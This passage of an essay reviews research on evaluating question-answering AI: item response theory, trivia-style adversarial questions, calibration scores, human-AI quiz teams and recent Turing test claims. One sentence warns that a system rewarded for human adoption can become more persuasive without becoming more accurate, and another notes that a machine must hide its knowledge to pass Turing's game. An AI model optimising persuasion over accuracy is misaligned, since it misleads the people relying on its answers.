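where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. This is greatest at $p = 0.5$, and at $p = 0.95$ it is only about a fifth as much. In a simulation, Rodriguez and colleagues estimated the properties of the questions from 80 percent of the systems and then ranked the rest on as few questions as possible. With small samples, choosing the most discriminating questions came closer to the full ranking than choosing at random. Choosing the hardest ones did worse than random. Anyone who builds an exam by collecting whatever current models fail should take note of that.

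The model also helped find mistakes in the dataset. A question has negative discrimination if weaker systems are more likely than stronger ones to get it right, which usually means the question is flawed. The worst question asked why demand for rentals had decreased, but the passage describes a fall in the number of rental units. Another asked for two types of Turing machine. The passage lists six, but the answer key accepted only one pair, and no system answered correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected sixty questions and found far more errors among those with negative discrimination. Errors were difficult to judge, and agreement among three of the researchers was only 0.344, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

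All this supports the general point that some questions are worth much more than others. It doesn't show that quiz questions discriminate better than users' questions, because SQuAD is a Manchester dataset too. Showing that would require testing the same systems on both kinds of questions, and Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber don't offer such a comparison.

Later work weakens the efficiency argument in another way. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) cites researchers who used IRT to cut benchmarks to as few as 100 examples while reproducing the full rankings. If enough systems have been tested on a large, inefficient benchmark, a researcher can extract a small, efficient one from it, whichever paradigm the original followed.

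Questions that every system answers correctly are useless for ranking, but they may be most of what people ask. A benchmark without them would make every system look worse than its users find it. A test of intelligence can still drop them, but a Cranfield benchmark, which estimates how well a system serves people, has to keep them or correct for their absence. This problem gives Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber a better argument than Watson does.

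The same difference affects how long a benchmark lasts. John Lalor and colleagues, in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), pointed out that a question is no longer useful to researchers once every system passes it. How well a question discriminates between systems therefore depends on which systems are tested. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the word puzzles of Wordle Arena, which are generally harder and vary more in difficulty. The analysis suggests that GPQA could quickly go from hard to too easy, while Wordle Arena should keep producing challenging cases. Under the Manchester paradigm, a test that every system passes needs replacing. Under the Cranfield paradigm, it would be a success if every system could answer everything users ask, even though the benchmark could no longer be used to find the best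 system.

### What Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber recommend

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber mainly ask researchers to decide why they are working on QA before they start. They describe the choice as one between building artificial general intelligence (or at least machines that understand language better) and serving users. Researchers who want to serve users should make sure their scores reflect user satisfaction. Those who want to test intelligence should look for features of language and groups of people that user data covers poorly. Stating a goal won't stop others from using a dataset for something else, but it makes the mismatch easier to notice.

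To show the value of user-centred evaluation, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber cite an estimate that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. The estimate is much less certain than it looks. It comes from Rowe, Wood and colleagues' *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), a study that NIST commissioned about its own programme. They surveyed search researchers, nearly all of whom had used TREC's resources. On average, the respondents guessed that finding something on the web took about half as long in 2009 as in 1999, and credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement.

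Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had written that TREC revitalised research on search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that TREC's influence on web search had been weaker since the early 2000s, because its collections were smaller than those of the search companies. Most of the decade covered by the estimate falls in that period. The study's other main figure, a benefit of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent, includes only benefits to researchers, who had direct experience of what they were valuing.

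Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber also want universities and funding agencies to support Manchester work. Companies already have a financial reason to please users, and they hold the data to do it, most of which they keep private. Carefully written trivia is unlikely to change how a smart assistant answers, but it can expose blind spots, and public contests can teach people what AI can and can't do. But IBM paid for Watson's *Jeopardy!* campaign and Scale AI helped to build Humanity's Last Exam, so companies will evidently fund tests of intelligence when a good score is worth advertising. Universities may matter more for tests that could make a product look bad, or that concern people with little money to spend.

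Another recommendation is to look beyond what users ask today. People learn what a system can't do and stop asking for it. With voice assistants, for example, they avoid complicated sentences and names that the software is likely to mishear. A benchmark built from their questions will contain few difficult ones, so a system can do well on it without becoming more capable. This is a good reason for Cranfield researchers to borrow harder questions from the Manchester paradigm, but only those that users would ask once they could expect an answer.

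Finally, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber want evaluation to allow dialogue. A system asked when Raphael painted the Mona Lisa should point out that he didn't, and an examiner who hears "Bush" should be able to ask which one. A benchmark that compares one reply with a list of accepted answers can't score either exchange. Its makers would need to find out whether the correction left the user better informed, and to decide how much credit an answerer deserves after a hint. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber suspect that as such interactions become richer, improvements made for one paradigm may no longer carry over to the other.

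## The paper's place in Boyd-Graber's critique of evaluation

Boyd-Graber's critique of evaluation began with topic models, which sort large collections of documents by theme. Researchers promoted them as a tool for lawyers and journalists, but tuned them to predict the words of unseen documents. Boyd-Graber recalls in *Personal Statement on My Research* (2023) that when he and his colleagues checked whether people could make sense of the themes, the models that predicted better tended to produce themes that made less sense. An automatic substitute for the human check later became standard. Of forty recent papers in one survey, 36 used some form of it, and none had people judge the themes. He later made much the same complaint about QA systems, saying that their builders rarely have users try them.

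### Questions written against a machine

The Manchester side of the 2021 paper came out of Boyd-Graber's work on trivia. His group's quiz bowl system, QANTA, had beaten some very good players, but he writes that he still didn't believe it was better at answering questions. So in *Trick Me If You Can* (2019), Eric Wallace, Rodriguez, Boyd-Graber and colleagues had trivia writers look for what the system couldn't do.

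The University of Maryland iSchool's *Seeing How Computers “Think” Helps Humans Stump Machines* (2019) describes the method. As a writer typed a question, the screen listed the computer's guesses and highlighted the words that had led to them. One writer asked which composer's *Variations on a Theme by Haydn* was inspired by Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The computer correctly guessed Brahms, and the screen highlighted "Ferdinand Pohl". When the writer changed the name to "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", the computer could no longer answer correctly, though expert players still could.

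The writers produced 1,213 such questions. The researchers then tested them on computers and on human teams that ranged from second-string high school teams to *Jeopardy!* champions, and even the weakest human team beat the strongest computer. The computers did poorly on paraphrases and on clues that required calculation or several steps of reasoning. Questions written to defeat a keyword search system also defeated a neural network, so the weaknesses the writers found were not limited to one program.

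But the advantage didn't last. A few years later, GPT-4 could answer 80 percent of these questions after seeing only 60 percent of the clues. An adversarial question that is hard for the machines its writer knows about may be easy for later ones.

### Leaderboards as trivia tournaments

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2020), argue that a leaderboard is effectively a trivia tournament, because in both someone writes questions, advertises them, collects answers and declares a winner. They think question-answering researchers should copy quiz organisers, who have spent decades learning to do this fairly.

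Their first lesson is to remove ambiguity. Natural Questions includes the query "what year did the us hockey team win the Olympics" and gives the answers 1960 and 1980. Those answers are complete only if the user meant the men's ice hockey team, since the women's team won in 1998 and 2018. A system gets credit for matching the dataset's assumptions. Good quiz writers prevent such confusion in the wording of the question. One writer, whose intended answer was the television doctor Gregory House, began by warning that the character is not Sherlock Holmes, although he lives at 221B.

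Quiz writers also specify which answers to accept. One whose answer was "potential energy" told the moderator to accept specific types of it, to ask for more if a player said "energy", and to reject "potential". If such a list omits a correct answer, contestants can protest. By contrast, one dataset of *Jeopardy!* clues accepts only "Mark Twain" for a question about his early journalism, so a system that answers "Samuel Clemens", his real name, gets no credit.

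Boyd-Graber and Börschinger compared two systems on SQuAD, where the newer one led by almost four F1 points. They inspected 100 of the questions it had won and judged about two-thirds of the wins spurious. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially identical, in seven the answer key omitted a correct alternative, and in five the question was bad. They propose a smaller test set every year. All the systems would be tested on it at once, and their developers could then contest the rulings.

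Chatbots have made marking answers harder still. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)*, report that automatic methods that take little compute often disagree with human judges, particularly about long answers from language models. The group later used the paper's method to help mark answers in its tournaments.

The remaining lesson is to write "Goldilocks" questions, which a system has roughly an even chance of getting right. In a simulation, 2,500 questions were enough to separate two systems reliably if every question discriminated between them. If three-quarters of the questions were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked, it took 15,000. The leaderboard study later used item response theory to make this efficiency argument precise.

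The hockey question is a bad question by trivia standards. But under the distinction that Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber drew a year later, a Cranfield benchmark should keep it because people do type such queries. The benchmark should also give credit to a system that asks which team the user means. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger partly anticipated this. They accept ambiguous queries and object only to benchmarks that hide the ambiguity, and they admit that the trivia community doesn't understand what real users need.

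### Confidence as well as knowledge

After 2021, the group paid more attention to calibration. For *GRACE* (2025), Sung, Fleisig and colleagues had expert writers produce 243 pyramidal questions. The writers again watched a model as they worked, this time GPT-3.5, and tried to keep it from finding the answer until the last sentence or two. Seventeen teams of experienced players then played 93 live matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. Either side could buzz, meaning interrupt with an answer.

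Sung and colleagues also devised a score called CalScore, on which lower is better:

$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\big(\text{average over clues of } (1-h)\,g\,c\big)$$

At each clue, $g$ is 1 if the model's guess is right and -1 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. The term $h$ is the proportion of human buzzes up to that point that were correct, and $r$ rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. A wrong guess at 90 percent confidence counts as -0.9 if no human team has found the answer yet, but only as -0.18 once $h$ reaches 0.8. The weighting brings a Cranfield concern into a Manchester test, because a confident mistake does most harm to someone who can't tell it is wrong.

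GPT-4 scored 0.588 when it stated its confidence in words, GPT-4o 0.604 and Mistral 0.881. These scores don't measure calibration alone. Suppose that a model says it is 30 percent confident on clues where it is right 30 percent of the time, which is perfect calibration. Leaving out the human weighting, its average is

$$0.3 \times (0.3 - 0.7) = -0.12.$$

A model that guessed equally well but always reported zero confidence would average 0, so it would score better despite being worse calibrated. To do really well on CalScore, a model has to answer correctly.

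A smaller survey gives cleaner evidence because it separates confidence from knowledge. Fifteen players read 35 to 40 of the questions clue by clue, and after each clue they wrote down a guess and said whether they would buzz. People were still better than the models at judging when to buzz. On most questions, they were more than 50 percent likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models were less than 45 percent likely to. People were also usually less likely than the models to buzz when they were wrong.

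In one match question, a clue mentioned Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly answered "Alice Walker". Sung and colleagues had encouraged the writers to use clues that drew confident wrong guesses from GPT-3.5. This is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, but it probably makes models look more overconfident on GRACE than they are on ordinary questions, so it is a poor way to estimate how often users will encounter that weakness.

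### People and machines on one team

In the group's next tournaments, people and machines were teammates. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 matches with 23 expert players and 16 AI agents, which outside developers had built from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Cohere Command-R. Stronger models have since appeared, so the results are a poor guide to how good AI teammates are now.

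Each team picked two AI agents, which it knew only by nickname. On the interruptible questions, an agent could buzz on its own, but its teammates could mute it. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90 percent confidence. The answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to mute it. Of the human buzzes, 20.0 percent were wrong, compared with 29.4 percent of the AI buzzes. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them unmuted.

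A team that won one of these questions got a three-part bonus question. The people first agreed on an answer without the agents' help. Then they saw the agents' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and made the final decision.

| Answer to the bonus questions | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| People before seeing the AI answers | 42.8 |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4 |
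| The better agent on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6 |
| The team's final answer | 81.7 |

Teams missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9 percent of opportunities, and AI misled them in 1.7 percent. Misses were far more common, at 64.5 percent, when one agent agreed with the people's wrong answer. When a team relied on the agents' confidence scores to revise its answer, it was right only 52.3 percent of the time. The two error rates suggest that people trust themselves too much, since teams more often stuck with a wrong answer than gave up a right one. Carroll, in the university's magazine, summarises the study as finding the opposite, that people believe in themselves less than they should.

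A test like this comes close to joining the two paradigms. The moderator knows the answer and examines the players, as in the Manchester paradigm. But the human players want the answer and don't know it, so they use the agent as a source of information, as a Cranfield user uses a search engine. Because Gor and colleagues recorded the answers at each stage, they could measure the agents' skill (59.4 percent) separately from their usefulness (an improvement from 42.8 to 81.7 percent).

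The usefulness applies only to this game, though. The writers chose questions on which people and machines would have different strengths, which favours teamwork. The players were also experts answering trivia for prizes, and a patient with a medical question may handle a confident wrong answer differently. A proper Cranfield test of a product would need the same design with the questions and people the product is meant to serve.

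QANTA is now also the name of a public competition, and its 2026 edition scores systems on buzzing, calibration and how often a human captain adopts their answers. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, describe an entry that topped the leaderboard. It buzzed only when the model's stated confidence was at least 90 percent, and it was right 72.5 percent of the time. They shortened its explanations because long ones put people off. Shorter explanations may well help a busy captain, but rewarding adoption is risky because a system can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Gor and colleagues found that people tended to trust explanations containing quotations, while signs of sound reasoning better predicted a correct answer.

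### Has a machine passed the Turing test?

Among later papers, the survey by Rogers and colleagues cites the 2021 paper, but GRACE, which Boyd-Graber co-wrote, doesn't. His draft textbook, *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the distinction between the Cranfield and Manchester paradigms and gives each a chapter.

Boyd-Graber, in *The Turing Test*, another chapter of the book, says that no machine has passed. A valid test, in his view, needs a skilled interrogator, an unrestricted domain, and players who know what game they are playing. He finds something missing in each of the best-known claims:

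| Claim | Boyd-Graber's objection |
|---|---|
| Psychiatrists couldn't tell PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient, from real patients | Doctors can't ask probing questions that might harm a patient |
| The Loebner Prize ran a yearly contest for chatbots | Its rules banned trick questions and limited the time |
| Google Duplex phoned restaurants and sounded human | The staff didn't know they were judging anything |
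| Meta's Cicero played the negotiation game Diplomacy without opponents noticing | Nobody had told them that a machine might be playing |

All of these are older than the experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time with the same instructions. Without a character to play, the two models were picked 36 and 38 percent of the time, respectively.

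The experiment clearly meets one of Boyd-Graber's conditions, because the interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine. It largely meets another, because the interrogators could ask about anything, but they had only five minutes for both conversations, and he criticises the Loebner Prize for its time limits. When Jones and Bergen later allowed 15 minutes, GPT-5 won 59 percent of the time and LLaMa again won 56 percent, according to Dolan (2026) in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

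In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) suspect that short games explain the positive results. They set no time limit, and only one interrogator in 37 games mistook the machine for the person. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, and even the newer GPT-4o won only 21 percent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The weaker model may therefore explain their result just as well as the extra time does.

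The experiment is weakest on Boyd-Graber's remaining condition, a skilled interrogator. Its interrogators were undergraduates and paid online participants, and most of them made small talk. They tended to take typing mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, give some reason to think that more skilled judges would do better. They compared short written answers by people and by GPT-5, and a simple statistical model could tell the two apart with 92.5 percent accuracy from features such as punctuation and typos. Human judges did better than chance but much worse than GPT-5, and they made only modest use of the evidence. Such evidence may be harder to spot in a live conversation.

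It is less clear who would count as skilled. Temtsin and colleagues note that Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. If skill means expertise in AI, then Boyd-Graber's test is stricter than Turing's. But knowing about AI may not help much. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), had 50 people read transcripts of similar games, and those who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate.

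Unless researchers define skill beforehand, a sceptic can dismiss any pass by calling the judges unskilled. One proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would solve this by holding a first round to find the people best at spotting machines, and a second in which only those people judge the machines. For now, it is fair to say that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test as most people understand it, and that Boyd-Graber's version remains untried.

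Boyd-Graber wants these games played in public, where judges can learn from one another and the public can see what AI can't do. He thinks this would also help keep the companies that sell AI honest. Public contests have a mixed record on this, and are more likely to succeed if someone other than the company sets the rules. Watson's match was very public, but Boyd-Graber complains that it blurred whether Watson was smarter than its opponents. His student Joy Wongkamjan and her colleagues corrected the earlier picture of Cicero by running about two dozen more games. Cicero usually won, but people could reliably detect it and found it less persuasive than human players.

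### What people can still measure

QANTA beat Ken Jennings in 2015, but in May 2019 it lost 190-160 to a team of four *Jeopardy!* champions. One of them, Roger Craig, thought his team would have won about 60 percent of rematches. In 2026 Boyd-Graber told Carroll that computers are now better than skilled humans on raw accuracy. On one recent set of quiz bowl questions, the computer got 70 percent right and the humans about 55 percent.

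Beating people is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's ability than it used to be. If two machines both beat every human team, those wins can't show which is better, though pyramidal questions can still rank the machines by how early they answer. Adversarial questions that people can still answer are also harder to write. Turing's game has a similar problem. Bergen says that it increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is, and a machine that knows far more than any person has to hide that knowledge to win.

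People remain useful as a reference for calibration, because their answers show where a machine's mistakes are likely to mislead someone. They are also needed to test whether a machine helps them. In chess, Carroll notes, teams of people and computers were the best players for years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, until computers alone overtook them in the 2010s. If the same happens in quiz bowl, the final answers of mixed teams will be less accurate than those of their best agent, and the tournaments will measure how much accuracy people lose by overruling it.
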